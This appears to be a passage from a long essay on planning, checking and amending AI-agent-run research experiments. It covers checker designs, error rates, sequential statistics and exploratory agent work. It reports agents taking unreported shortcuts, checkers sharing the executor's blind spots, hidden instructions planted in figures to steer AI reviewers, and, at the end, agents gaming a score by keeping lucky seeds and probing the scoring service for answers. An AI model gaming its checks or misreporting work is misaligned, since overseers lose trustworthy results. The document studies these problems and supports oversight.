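Software can do part of the comparison if the plan is in a form it can read. ABE-Ralph, the system that Yu and colleagues used for their 30 reproductions, stores each plan as a structured text file called a contract. The paper includes the contract for DPR, a search method that converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for close matches.

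The contract specifies two sets of test questions, three measures, and the keyword-search method BM25 as the baseline. One measure is the share of questions for which the top 20 results include a passage with the answer. The contract sets its expected value at 0.78 and its acceptable range at 0.73 to 0.80. DPR must beat BM25 on all three measures for the reproduction to succeed.

Even this contract is ambiguous, because it also allows results to differ from the original by 5%. A score of 0.81 would be within that tolerance but outside the acceptable range.

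ABE-Ralph applies three checks to the finished work. The main text of the paper describes stronger versions of them than the pseudocode in the appendix:

- *Numbers.* In the main text, the method must beat or trail the baseline as it did in the original paper, and its score must be close to the original. The pseudocode only looks for an entry for each dataset and for the tested method in the results file. It doesn't look for the baseline.
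- *Logic.* In the main text, a model compares the contract with the outputs and logs, to catch changes in the experiment that leave the scores plausible. In the pseudocode, Claude reads the contract's claims and the executor's own report, and decides whether the run met the claims fully, partly or not at all.
- *Code structure.* The program converts the code into a syntax tree, a map of its parts, and searches it for the components that the contract lists as essential. The main text adds a comparison with the structure of a reference version.

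The DPR contract lists no essential components, so there would be nothing to search for in the third check. A component can also be present in the code without ever running.

According to the main text, a run must pass all three checks, but in the pseudocode, Claude's verdict stands unless the results file is missing or the code check fails. The real program may do more than the pseudocode. If it doesn't, the outcome depends mostly on a language model's reading of the executor's report, which is the weakest evidence in the run record.

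Yu and colleagues estimated each check's contribution with an *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system at a time and measuring the effect. The full system scored 44.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the numbers check lowered the score by 0.7 points and removing the code-structure check lowered it by 1.6. Removing the logic check lowered it by 5.5 and made the scores much more variable. Yu and colleagues conclude that the logic check is the most important of the three for limiting shortcuts.

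The score doesn't fully support that conclusion. It is a weighted average of four ratings: the layout of the code repository (20%), freedom from crashes (25%), the rigour of the evaluation (25%) and completeness (30%). It doesn't include the share of deviations that the checks caught, or even the paper's separate rating for how well the work matched the original method.

The appendix also shows that the researchers removed instructions from the executor's prompts. For the logic check, they removed the requests for a deep audit and a root-cause analysis. The 5.5 points therefore probably mean that an agent does more complete work when told to audit itself. They are weak evidence about how well anyone can detect deviations afterwards.

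Two features of ABE-Ralph suit reproductions but would be harmful in a new experiment. The executor can see the expected result, and after a run it may patch the code and try again, by default up to three times, stopping once the results support the hypotheses. This is a sensible way to find bugs when the right answer is already known, but in a new experiment the agent would be repeating the experiment until it got the expected result.

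### How well AI checkers do

Human reviewers seldom compare a paper with its plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Researchers are now studying whether AI could make the comparison. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) studies this in economics, and *RegCheck* describes a free tool of the same name for medicine and the social sciences.

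RegCheck first converts the plan and the paper to text. The user then chooses which points to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome, and the software finds the most relevant passages in both documents. Finally, a language model judges each point separately, so that a mistake about the hypotheses, for example, doesn't influence its verdict on the statistics. For each point, it returns "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence", with quotations that the user can check.

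Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial and eleven points of comparison. RegCheck finds no deviation on five of them and a deviation on three. A kidney-function threshold changed from 30 to 45, which a tired reader could easily miss. The main outcome changed from the average change in blood sugar to the share of patients below a target. The trial also stopped at 212 participants instead of 300, which may have been reasonable. RegCheck labels the remaining three points "insufficient evidence". One is a planned measurement of body weight that the software couldn't find in the paper, so the reviewer should check the supplement before concluding that the researchers dropped it.

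The tool's accuracy is still unknown. Cummins and colleagues say it has caught deviations their own team members missed, but they call this anecdotal and are now comparing its results with those of human raters. People often disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the aim is for RegCheck to match human raters about as closely as they match one another. The tool compares a plan only with a paper. In the sycophancy example, it would probably flag the footnote about refusals, but it couldn't detect the wrong baseline.

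Results from the agents' journal suggest that AI referees do badly when they see only the text. Maier reports that the referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 defective drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these openly stated the limitation. In the AI editor's words, the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The fifth step in the procedure exists to make that distinction. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a basic check with scrambled text.

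A text-only reviewer can still be good at other tasks, such as picking the better of two papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on this task, using signals such as citations and conference acceptance to measure which paper was better. The best system was right 83.0% of the time. This doesn't show that it could catch a wrong baseline, because a well-written and widely cited paper can have one.

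The agents in Maier's account were much better at checks that involved running code. In audits, they recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested, with the help of a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. One guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A referee's objection was therefore worth testing before accepting it, and the labels "major" and "minor" were only a rough guide to whether it would change the conclusion.

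Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy could be anything from a rounding difference to a wrong conclusion, so people would have to do a lot of sorting to find the serious ones.

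People may still do this work better without AI in charge. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which 288 researchers, in 103 teams, tried to reproduce social science findings and detect errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it. The AI-led teams did worst, and the assisted teams did no better than the unassisted ones. The manuscript dates from March 2026, and current agents are probably better at this.

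### How many deviations get through

A checker that catches most deviations can still pass a lot of flawed work. Yu and colleagues found problems in 17 of their 30 runs. Suppose all 17 count as deviations, which is a slight overcount, and that a checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean runs. On average, it passes 3.4 of the 17 flawed runs and 11.7 of the 13 clean ones, so about 22.5% of the 15.1 runs it passes contain a deviation.

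In general, if a share d of all runs deviate, and the checker catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, then:

share of passed runs that deviate = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

The table gives the result for other values. Its last row uses the rates of the text-only referees in the agents' journal, which come from only 16 pairs of drafts.

| Runs that deviate | Deviations caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Passed runs that deviate |
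|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 80% | 10% | 22.5% |
| 57% | 95% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 57% | 69% | 63% | 52% |

Lowering the share of deviating runs from 57% to 20% helps slightly more than improving the checker from 80% to 95%. A clearer plan or a more realistic computing budget may therefore help more than a second round of checking. Approval from the text-only referees is very weak evidence that a run followed the plan, since it lowers the chance of a deviation only from 57% to 52%.

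Some deviations are harder to catch than others, but the calculation treats them all the same. A checker might find every missing baseline but hardly any subtle changes to a scoring script. The 22.5% would then consist mostly of subtle changes, and a person spot-checking the passed runs would probably miss them too.

A team can estimate its own checker's error rates by planting deviations in some of the runs that people have already examined closely. It could swap a baseline file or change a threshold, then see what the checker finds. Cummins and colleagues plan a similar test of RegCheck, using artificial plans and papers that contain known inconsistencies. The test needs a fair number of cases, because even if a checker catches 40 of 50 planted deviations, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Planted deviations may also be easier to spot than the ones agents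 make by themselves.

### When the checker makes the executor's mistakes

A second checker helps less the more its errors overlap with those of the first. If it also catches 80% of deviations and wrongly flags 10% of clean runs, and its errors are unrelated to the first checker's, only about 6% of the runs that pass both will deviate from the plan. If it catches only half of the deviations that the first one missed, the figure is about 14%. If it makes all the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 22.5%.

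The same problem arises when the executor and the checker are built on the same model. If the executor takes "unfiltered baseline" to mean the full dataset, another copy of the model may well interpret the phrase the same way and approve the baseline. ABE-Ralph runs this risk because Claude both carries out the experiments and judges the reports. About two-thirds of the 936 agents in Maier's account also ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots.

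Errors can remain even when a separate agent does the checking. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team in a protein design competition divided its agents into a coordinator, an executor and a reviewer. The reviewer helped, but errors remained because the agents shared assumptions. Rasheed and colleagues write that a reviewing agent often sees the same evidence as the writer, so it tends to confirm that the report is consistent and to miss earlier errors.

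Using another developer's model as the checker is a partial remedy. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had Claude carry out a study of 11,718 economics papers and ChatGPT replicate it independently. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they will still make some of the same errors.

Where the plan commits to something exact, ordinary software is a better checker than a model or a person. A program that compares two hashes or counts the lines in a training file doesn't have to interpret a word like "unfiltered" when it runs, though its author may have misinterpreted the word when writing it. Using software for these checks leaves fewer questions for a model or a person to judge. It also seems wise to have an AI checker read the code and logs before the report, so that the executor's explanation doesn't influence what it looks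 for.

The report might even contain text that manipulates the checker. Torres mentions cases, covered by the website Retraction Watch, in which published figures contained hidden instructions that could steer AI reviewers. An agent that has learned what its checker rewards might do something similar, although no executor did so in the cases described here.

### Whether checking takes more time than it saves

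Delegating an experiment saves time only if writing the plan and checking the work take less time than doing the experiment. Suppose the sycophancy experiment would take a researcher 16 hours by hand, writing the plan takes 4 hours, and checking a finished run takes 3. The checking time is within the range of one to seven hours that Goldacre and colleagues needed per clinical trial. With the first checker in the table, about half the runs pass. If the researcher sends each rejected run back and the next attempt has the same chance of passing, they will check two runs on average. The total is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 hours, a saving of 6 hours.

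For an experiment that would take 8 hours by hand, the same planning and checking would waste 2 hours. These figures are illustrative, and they somewhat overstate the time that planning adds, because a researcher working alone would also need to think about the design. Still, the approach seems to suit long experiments, or series of experiments that can share most of a plan.

AI checkers can considerably reduce the time a researcher spends on checking. The 1,408 reviews in the agents' journal cost $52.65, or less than four cents each, though reviews by text-only referees are of little value. Cummins and colleagues expect a user to go through a RegCheck report in minutes. If an AI checker prepared the evidence for each commitment and the researcher needed only half an hour to confirm it, the total for the sycophancy experiment would fall to 5 hours, including 4 spent on the plan, and even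 the 8-hour experiment would be worth delegating.

Sometimes the cheapest check is to have another agent carry out the plan from the beginning. The papers in Zhang and colleagues' study cost about $9 each to produce, and the agents took between 4 and 13 hours per paper on average. If two agents from different developers follow the same plan and get the same answer, a coding error by one of them is unlikely to explain the result. But for an experiment that trains a large model, a second run may cost far more than a few hours of a person's time.

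A person can test whether the automatic checks are working by fully reviewing a random sample of the runs that passed them. If 22.5% of those runs contained a deviation from the plan, a sample of ten would include at least one run with a deviation about 92% of the time. At 3 hours per run, the review would take 30 hours, which is a lot for a single experiment but not for a team whose agents complete hundreds. The sample would have to be random, because reviewing only suspicious runs would reveal little about the rest.

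## Changing the plan while the work is under way

Sometimes the plan, rather than the executor, is at fault. People change a plan for four main reasons:

- *A step cannot be run.* A dataset has disappeared from its website, or a model does not fit in the computer's memory.
- *The plan contains a mistake.* It specifies the wrong statistical test, or some of its test questions have wrong answers.
- *Outside conditions change.* A provider withdraws the judge model halfway through.
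- *Early results suggest something better.* Another measure shows a larger effect than the planned one.

Changes prompted by early results threaten the conclusion most. When a provider withdraws a model, the change doesn't depend on what the experiment has found, so it can't favour a lucky result. But early results are partly luck, and if the team changes the plan to follow them, the final test still includes those lucky results, a problem studied under the name selective inference. Suppose an experiment has ten unrelated measures and the treatment affects none of them. Halfway through, the team switches to the measure with the largest difference, and at the end it tests that measure on all the data. The team will find a statistically significant effect about 21% of the time instead of 5%. Even with two measures, the rate is about 8%. If the team tests the new measure only on data collected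 after the switch, the rate returns to 5%.

It is not always easy to tell whether a team changed its plan to fix a mistake or because of the results. Teams are more likely to look for bugs after a disappointing result than after the one they wanted, so a team may find a real mistake in the plan only because the results led it to look.

### When following the plan would be worse

Refusing every change can ruin a study. Suppose the plan for a clinical trial is to test two doses and continue with whichever is more effective at the halfway point. The doses turn out to be about equally effective, but the higher one raises an unexpected safety concern. If the higher dose is slightly more effective, a team that follows the rule exactly has to continue with it.

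In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) argues that researchers should judge a deviation by its effect on the *severity* of the test, meaning how likely the test was to show that the claim is false if it is false. A deviation can lower or raise severity, and it can also make the conclusion more valid. Lakens discusses five situations: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violated assumptions, and the failure of a background hypothesis. One background hypothesis of the sycophancy plan is that the judge model can recognise when a chatbot agrees with a false claim. If it can't, following the plan will produce a precise measurement of something other than sycophancy.

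Rubin (2025) objects that a deviation prompted by the data raises the rate of false positives by an unknown amount, even if it makes the analysis more valid. Once a plan allows such deviations, readers can no longer tell how severe the test was. The objection is strong for changes made after someone has seen results, but much weaker for a change the team would have made whatever the data looked like. An amendment therefore has to record what people and agents had seen when they proposed it.

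### The steps of an amendment

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. The executor stops the part of the work that the change would affect.
2. It writes down the reason for the change, and which results any person or agent has seen.
3. Someone other than the executor approves or rejects the request, preferably without seeing the results.
4. The team freezes the amendment as a separate, dated file and leaves the original plan as it was.
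5. The final report gives the results under both versions of the plan where possible, and says which version decides the verdict.

Archives for human researchers have similar rules. PsychArchives, a psychology repository, lets researchers who have not yet had access to the data register a new version of their plan with a new timestamp, and it keeps the old version on record. Its guide, *Update your preregistration*, recommends submitting a structured list of deviations with the manuscript.

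The software package *prereg* covers the second and fourth steps. An amendment must give the hash of the plan it changes, list the sections it replaces, give a reason, and state what the author had seen when writing it. The package checks that last statement against the project's ledger of runs, as it does when freezing a plan. It accepts amendments written after the results, but labels them as written after the results.

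Each experiment should have its own ledger. If one ledger covers a whole repository, a recorded run from any experiment counts for all the others. In a shared repository where agents run several experiments a day, almost every amendment would soon carry a warning, and the warnings would mean little.

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) describe a late correction to a preregistered study. AI agents ran a simulated greenhouse for a year and then recommended a way of growing the crop, which Ding and Feng compared with the recommendations of a numerical optimiser. After the first part of the study, they found that their software had passed settings in the wrong order to the optimiser and to a prediction tool that the agents could use. On separate development data, this mistake had roughly doubled the tool's error at day 90 of a crop.

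Ding and Feng froze a corrected version, left the agents' prompts unchanged, and reran all 192 of the optimiser's campaigns with the same sites and seeds. Only 26 of the agents' campaigns had used the faulty tool. For these, they replayed the recorded conversation up to the tool's first output and let the agent continue from there. They also had to choose one of the optimiser's settings again, and used the rule from the original plan.

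The correction raised the optimiser's average profit from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre. Its lead over one of the agents, GLM-5.3 Flash, grew from 1.43 to 3.99 euros and became statistically significant. A correction that comes after the first results and strengthens the main finding warrants caution. But the bug shows up in data unrelated to those results, and Ding and Feng print the original and corrected figures side by side for every main and secondary test, so a sceptical reader can use the originals.

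### An amendment to the sycophancy plan

In the sycophancy experiment, the user in each of the 293 test questions is supposed to say something false. After five of the eight models have answered, the executor might notice a question in which the user is right while checking that the files are complete. The judge would wrongly count a model that agrees with this user as sycophantic. The executor would then ask for an amendment and keep training the remaining three models, because the change doesn't affect training.

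| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Amends | The frozen plan, identified by its hash |
| Replaces | The list of test questions. Drop every question in which the user's claim is true. |
| Reason | The plan defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false claim, and at least one claim is true. |
| What anyone had seen | The executor had read 12 raw answers. The judge had labelled none, so no sycophancy rates existed. |
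| Choice of questions | Two people check all 293 claims against reference works, without access to any model's answers. |
| Approval | The author of the plan, the next morning |
| Reporting | Give results for both sets of questions. The shorter set decides the verdict. |

The two people find 20 true claims, which leaves 273 questions. The invented results below use the original plan's analysis and decision rule.

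| | All 293 questions | 273 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models | 29.0% | 24.2% |
| Filtered models | 23.5% | 21.2% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.1 to 8.8 | −0.7 to 6.6 |
| Verdict | For the filter | Open |

The baseline models agreed with 19 of the 20 users who were right, but the filtered models agreed with only 11. Filtering had made the chatbot contradict people who were right, which counted as an improvement under the original plan. An executor that followed that plan exactly would have passed every check and reported a success.

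The timing of the amendment also matters. Dropping the true claims would still have been correct if the team had found them after seeing the rates, but readers would have wondered whether the team had checked the questions only because it disliked the first verdict.

### Settling changes in advance

A team can predict many problems and decide in the plan what to do about them. For example, the plan might require the executor to switch to a named backup if the provider withdraws the judge model, and to have the backup relabel the answers of all eight models so that the same judge grades both arms. This if-then branch is part of the plan, so an executor that follows it has not deviated and needs no approval.

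A list of permitted repairs does the same for technical faults. In Yu and colleagues' system for reproducing machine learning papers, for example, an agent whose program runs out of memory may halve the number of images it processes at once, but it may not shrink the images from 256 pixels a side to 64. Halving the batch slows training, but the program can add up the results of two half-batches before each update, which leaves the training nearly the same. The repair does change the method slightly for networks with layers that average over the batch. The smaller images contain a sixteenth of the pixels, so the model would be learning a different task.

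A list for the sycophancy experiment might look like this:

| Problem | Allowed without asking | Not allowed without an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs out of memory | Halve the batch and combine two half-batches per update, in both arms | Shorten the conversations or use a smaller model |
| A run crashes | Restart it once with the same seed | Change the seed or the training settings |
| The judge returns a label that the program can't read | Ask again once with the same prompt | Reword the prompt or drop the answer |
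| The provider withdraws the judge | Use the named backup for all eight models | Pick a different judge |

Repairs should apply to both arms even if only one has the problem. Otherwise, part of the difference between the arms may come from the repair.

Where possible, software should block the forbidden changes, for instance by making the data files read-only, because a written list is not enough. Yu and colleagues' system had a rule of this kind, and its agent still took unreported shortcuts in some runs. The system also does a trial run on five to ten samples before the main experiment, which reveals many memory and file problems before there are any results that could influence how they are fixed.

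### Planned looks at early results

Looking at results early can save computing time, because the team can stop if the effect is already obvious or is clearly not going to appear. But each extra look raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no effect and the team tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, it will get a false positive about 8.3% of the time. This is lower than the 9.75% for two independent tests because the final test includes the data from the first. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of Lakens's online statistics textbook, gives the rates for more looks: 14.2% for five, 37.4% for 100 and 53.0% for 1,000. An agent that recomputes the result after every batch of answers might look 1,000 times, which a person is unlikely to do.

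The standard remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. With two equally spaced looks, the Pocock correction uses a threshold of 0.0294 at both to bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. For a 90% chance of detecting the effect, this design needs 10% more data than a single-look design if it runs to the end. If the effect is as large as the team expected, the experiment stops halfway 59% of the time and uses 22% less data on average than the single-look design. If there is no effect, it uses about 8% more on average.

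The O'Brien-Fleming correction is very strict early on and close to the usual threshold at the end. With three looks, the p-value has to be below about 0.0005 at the first, 0.014 at the second and 0.045 at the third. It suits a team that wants to watch for problems and would stop early only for an overwhelming result.

Both corrections assume a fixed schedule. *Alpha spending* handles delays by treating the 5% as a budget that the looks use up. In the textbook's example, the researcher plans three looks, the first after 66 participants, but can't analyse the data until there are 76. The threshold for the first look rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253, and the threshold for the second falls from 0.0217 to 0.0204. The method works only if the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results, so it fails if an executor takes an extra look because the numbers seem promising.

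Checking the results halfway through the sycophancy experiment would be of little use because, with two runs per arm and the Pocock threshold, the check would detect a real ten-point drop only about a fifth of the time.

### Rules for adaptive clinical trials

Drug regulators have detailed rules for trials that change while they are under way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on adaptive designs in November 2019, and the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries, endorsed a draft of a common guideline, E20, in June 2025. The FDA published the draft that September, marked "Not for implementation". E20 is probably still a draft, since the final guidelines reported as adopted were on other subjects. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*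 reports that the one adopted at the mid-2026 assembly was about good clinical practice, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH adopted one on stability testing in November.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) counts a change as adaptive only if the protocol provided for it before the trial began. It does not cover amendments prompted by unexpected results. The draft calls for a clear rule for every adaptation, but how strictly the team must follow the rule depends on the statistical method. For example, the draft favors *nonbinding* rules for stopping a trial that seems unlikely to succeed. The team can then override the rule and continue without raising the rate of false positives, because the thresholds for success were set without assuming that the trial would stop.

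The draft also warns that a trial that stops early for success tends to exaggerate the effect, because it stops when the data happen to look extreme. Such trials need estimates that correct for this bias. The same applies to an agent that stops training new models as soon as the filter seems to work.

Much of the draft is about who may see interim results. If a treatment seems to be failing, doctors may recruit different patients and patients may drop out, and no analysis can correct for that. The draft therefore recommends that only an independent committee see results by treatment group. Even the committee's decisions can reveal interim results. If the new sample size is calculated from the observed effect, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the effect from it, so the draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes.

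This separation is easier to arrange with agents than with hospitals. A small program can compute the interim result, store it where the executor has no access, and return only "continue" or "stop". The executor then has no interim result to favour when it makes choices the plan leaves open.

### E-values, which allow stopping at any time

Corrected thresholds suit one test repeated on a growing dataset. An *e-value* also works for a series of different experiments, each chosen using the results of earlier ones. It is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like the money a gambler has after betting £1 at fair odds that the effect is real. If there is no effect, the gambler can't expect a profit, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. The gambler can bet the whole sum on the next experiment, so the e-values of successive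 experiments multiply. A researcher who stops when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however often they look.

The gambler has to place each bet before seeing the data that will settle it. So an agent can use early results to choose the next experiment, as long as that experiment uses new data.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system built on this principle. One agent receives a broad hypothesis and proposes a measurable consequence to test. It can see the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data. Another model checks that the consequence follows from the hypothesis. An execution agent then writes the analysis and obtains a p-value, which the system turns into an e-value.

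In the paper's example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The figures fit the conversion e = 1/(2√p):

| Test | p-value | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity track that of related genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter its activity also affect immune cells? | Test failed | | |
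| Do rare mutations go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

The final product is correct only if the failed test was also counted as 0.5, like a test that found nothing. The target false positive rate was 10%, so a product of 10 was enough to accept the hypothesis.

This freedom reduces statistical power. A p-value of 0.05 converts to an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach an e-value of 10.

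Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. On three sets of hypotheses, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10%, close to the target. An older way of combining p-values, which doesn't account for optional stopping, gave false-positive rates of 17% to 31%. With real data, POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses.

The guarantee holds only if the agents choose relevant tests and read the p-values correctly. Without the model that checks relevance, the false-positive rate rose to 30% or more on the two biology sets. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the whole system, the rate reached 78% on one of them. These models are about two years old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the e-values don't show whether a test was irrelevant or an agent misread a p-value, so a person has to check for those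 errors separately.

### Whether agents act on early results

Being allowed to change the plan helps only if the agent pays attention to what it finds. In Ding and Feng's greenhouse, each crop took 180 days, and the agents had four compartments and one year. They could have planted two compartments first and used mid-season readings from those crops to decide what to plant in the others. But in at least 94% of the campaigns with mid-season readings, the agents planted nothing more until the first crops had finished, so the readings never changed what they planted. An agent stopped a crop early only once.

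This probably did little harm to their results. The optimiser did use mid-season readings and gained nothing from them, so the readings may not have been very informative. The three agents also ran on cheap models, and stronger ones might behave differently.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found a different problem in agents that had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of many candidates. The agents used 75% to 96% of their measurements on candidates they had already measured, while simple scripted rules used a quarter of theirs this way. The repeats helped the agents choose well among the candidates they had tested, but that gain was smaller than the loss from testing so few.

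*Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) reports a more successful case, in which an agent measured the electrical properties of a magnetic material. After a first survey with 85 points per sweep of the magnetic field, the agent switched to 25 points with six repeats each and kept the same range. Validated software carried out the measurements, and people stayed in charge of anything physical. This is a single demonstration, but the change was sensible, and the agent made it before the main series of measurements.

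It therefore seems risky to assume that an executor will notice an important early result. If a result should change the experiment, the plan can require the executor to compute a specific number at a set point and state what follows from it.

### Who approves a change

An agent that finishes an experiment in an afternoon may reach a problem at six in the evening and wait until the next morning for an answer. If waiting is the only option, the team will be tempted to let the agent decide. But the agent can usually keep working on whatever the change doesn't affect, as in the amendment about the test questions. If both versions take few resources to run, the agent can also run both and let a person choose between them before anyone sees the results.

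The team can also reserve people's time for the changes that matter most. Permitted repairs need no approval. A separate AI could approve changes that leave the claim, measure, analysis and decision rule alone, provided nobody has seen any results, and a person could review its decisions once a day. All other changes should need a person's approval, and the executor should not treat silence as approval. If no answer comes by a set deadline, it should stop and report the experiment as unfinished.

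The AI approver, like an AI checker, should preferably come from a different developer than the executor. How well AIs would judge such requests is an open question. An approval process also can't help if the executor ignores the answer, and agents have sometimes ignored instructions sent during a run.

Whoever approves the change should assess the reason for it without knowing which verdict it would help, so the request should describe the problem and leave out the results. "The judge can't read 9% of the answers" is enough to decide on. If the executor adds that dropping those answers would make the effect significant, the approver can no longer assess the reason by itself.

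A team that has to amend its plan many times, say five, probably didn't know enough about its subject to write a confirmatory plan. Similarly, the E20 draft advises sponsors who want several adaptations in one confirmatory trial to consider whether they need more exploratory trials first.

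## Exploratory research that cannot be fully planned

Exploratory work often starts without a hypothesis. Suppose the sycophancy team has no suspicions about its training data and asks an agent to find out why the chatbot agrees with mistaken users. If the plan is only to "look for causes in the data", almost any work conforms to it, so a reviewer learns little from checking that the agent followed it. If the plan lists five possible causes, the reviewer can easily check the work, but an agent that discovers a sixth has deviated from the plan.

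The same problem comes up when the aim is to find a measure or a method. A researcher looking for a way to tell whether a model is honest can't specify the measure in advance, because the research is meant to produce it. An agent searching for a better training method changes the method after every attempt. If people had to approve each change as an amendment, they would spend time on approvals before there was any conclusion to protect.

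### The debate over preregistration and discovery

In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) distinguish prediction from *postdiction*, which means explaining results that are already known. Feest and Devezer (2025) describe a widely held view that postdiction is acceptable for finding new hypotheses in old data, as long as researchers don't present the same data as confirming them. Bakker and colleagues, including Nosek, write that starting with exploratory analysis can be more efficient when there is no clear theory or the data are complex. The resulting hypothesis should then be tested on new data.

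*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) rejects two arguments for preregistration. One is that it solves statistical problems, such as the extra false positives from running many tests. The other is that writing a plan nudges people to think harder about their theories. The paper argues that a test is informative only if the statistical model fits the theory behind it, and that a plan does little to improve the fit. A team could preregister a flawless test of whether filtering reduces answers that begin "You're right" without good reason to think that this phrase indicates sycophancy.

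The objection is sound for theories but seems too broad for statistics. An analysis fixed in advance would have prevented most of the false findings that Gunsilius and colleagues' agents reported in simulated trials, however good or bad the theory. Lakens (2019) defends preregistration in a similarly limited way. Its purpose is to prevent bias from selective reporting, so it applies when researchers estimate something about a population from a sample, whereas developing a theory has different needs.

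*Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020), which Lakens also co-authored, argues that stricter rules exposed a deeper problem in psychology. Many researchers who tried to preregister a test could not say how large an effect their theory predicted, or what result would contradict it, so they used conventional defaults. Scheel and colleagues attribute this to a weak *derivation chain*, the series of concepts, measures and assumptions that connects a theory to a statistical prediction. When the chain is weak, a prediction may fail because of the measure and not the theory.

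Scheel and colleagues recommend strengthening the weakest link before testing anything. In the early 18th century, for example, Charles Dufay tested which materials could be electrified and how distance affected the attraction between them. These experiments led to the hypothesis that there are two types of electricity. Dufay could not have planned to test that hypothesis, but the experiments were systematic. Scheel and colleagues therefore call the split between confirmatory and exploratory research a false dichotomy, since much useful groundwork has a purpose but tests no hypothesis. In the sycophancy experiment, this groundwork would have included checking that users' claims in the test questions were false. The team did this only after five models had answered the questions.

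Danielle Navarro builds computational models of human learning and reasoning. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, Navarro writes that while constructing a model, "I cannot prespecify an analysis plan because I don't have one". There are enormously many possible models, and the final one emerges from many rounds of revision. Anyone who later wants to test it properly needs to know which alternatives Navarro considered and dropped, because a model can look good simply by beating weak competitors. Recording these alternatives in a registry would take dozens of registrations per project, so Navarro instead keeps an open notebook, a version-controlled folder with a dated note for each step.

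Dirnagl is more hopeful in *Preregistration of exploratory research* and argues that preregistration needs only slight changes to suit discovery research. The disagreement matters less for agents than for people, because the software around an agent can save every command automatically, while a person has to remember to keep a notebook. Navarro's alternative, a full record in place of a full plan, is therefore easier to require of an agent.

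### Agents with a goal but no prescribed method

Two studies from Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents a score to raise and let them choose the methods. In the earlier one, from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

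PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The "best possible score" is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, so their best result partly reflects fitting to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. They also tried one method on a production-scale Claude model, but its half-point gain was within the noise.

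The agents gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. When the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents wrote tests and ran the programs, so they didn't need the weak model's labels.

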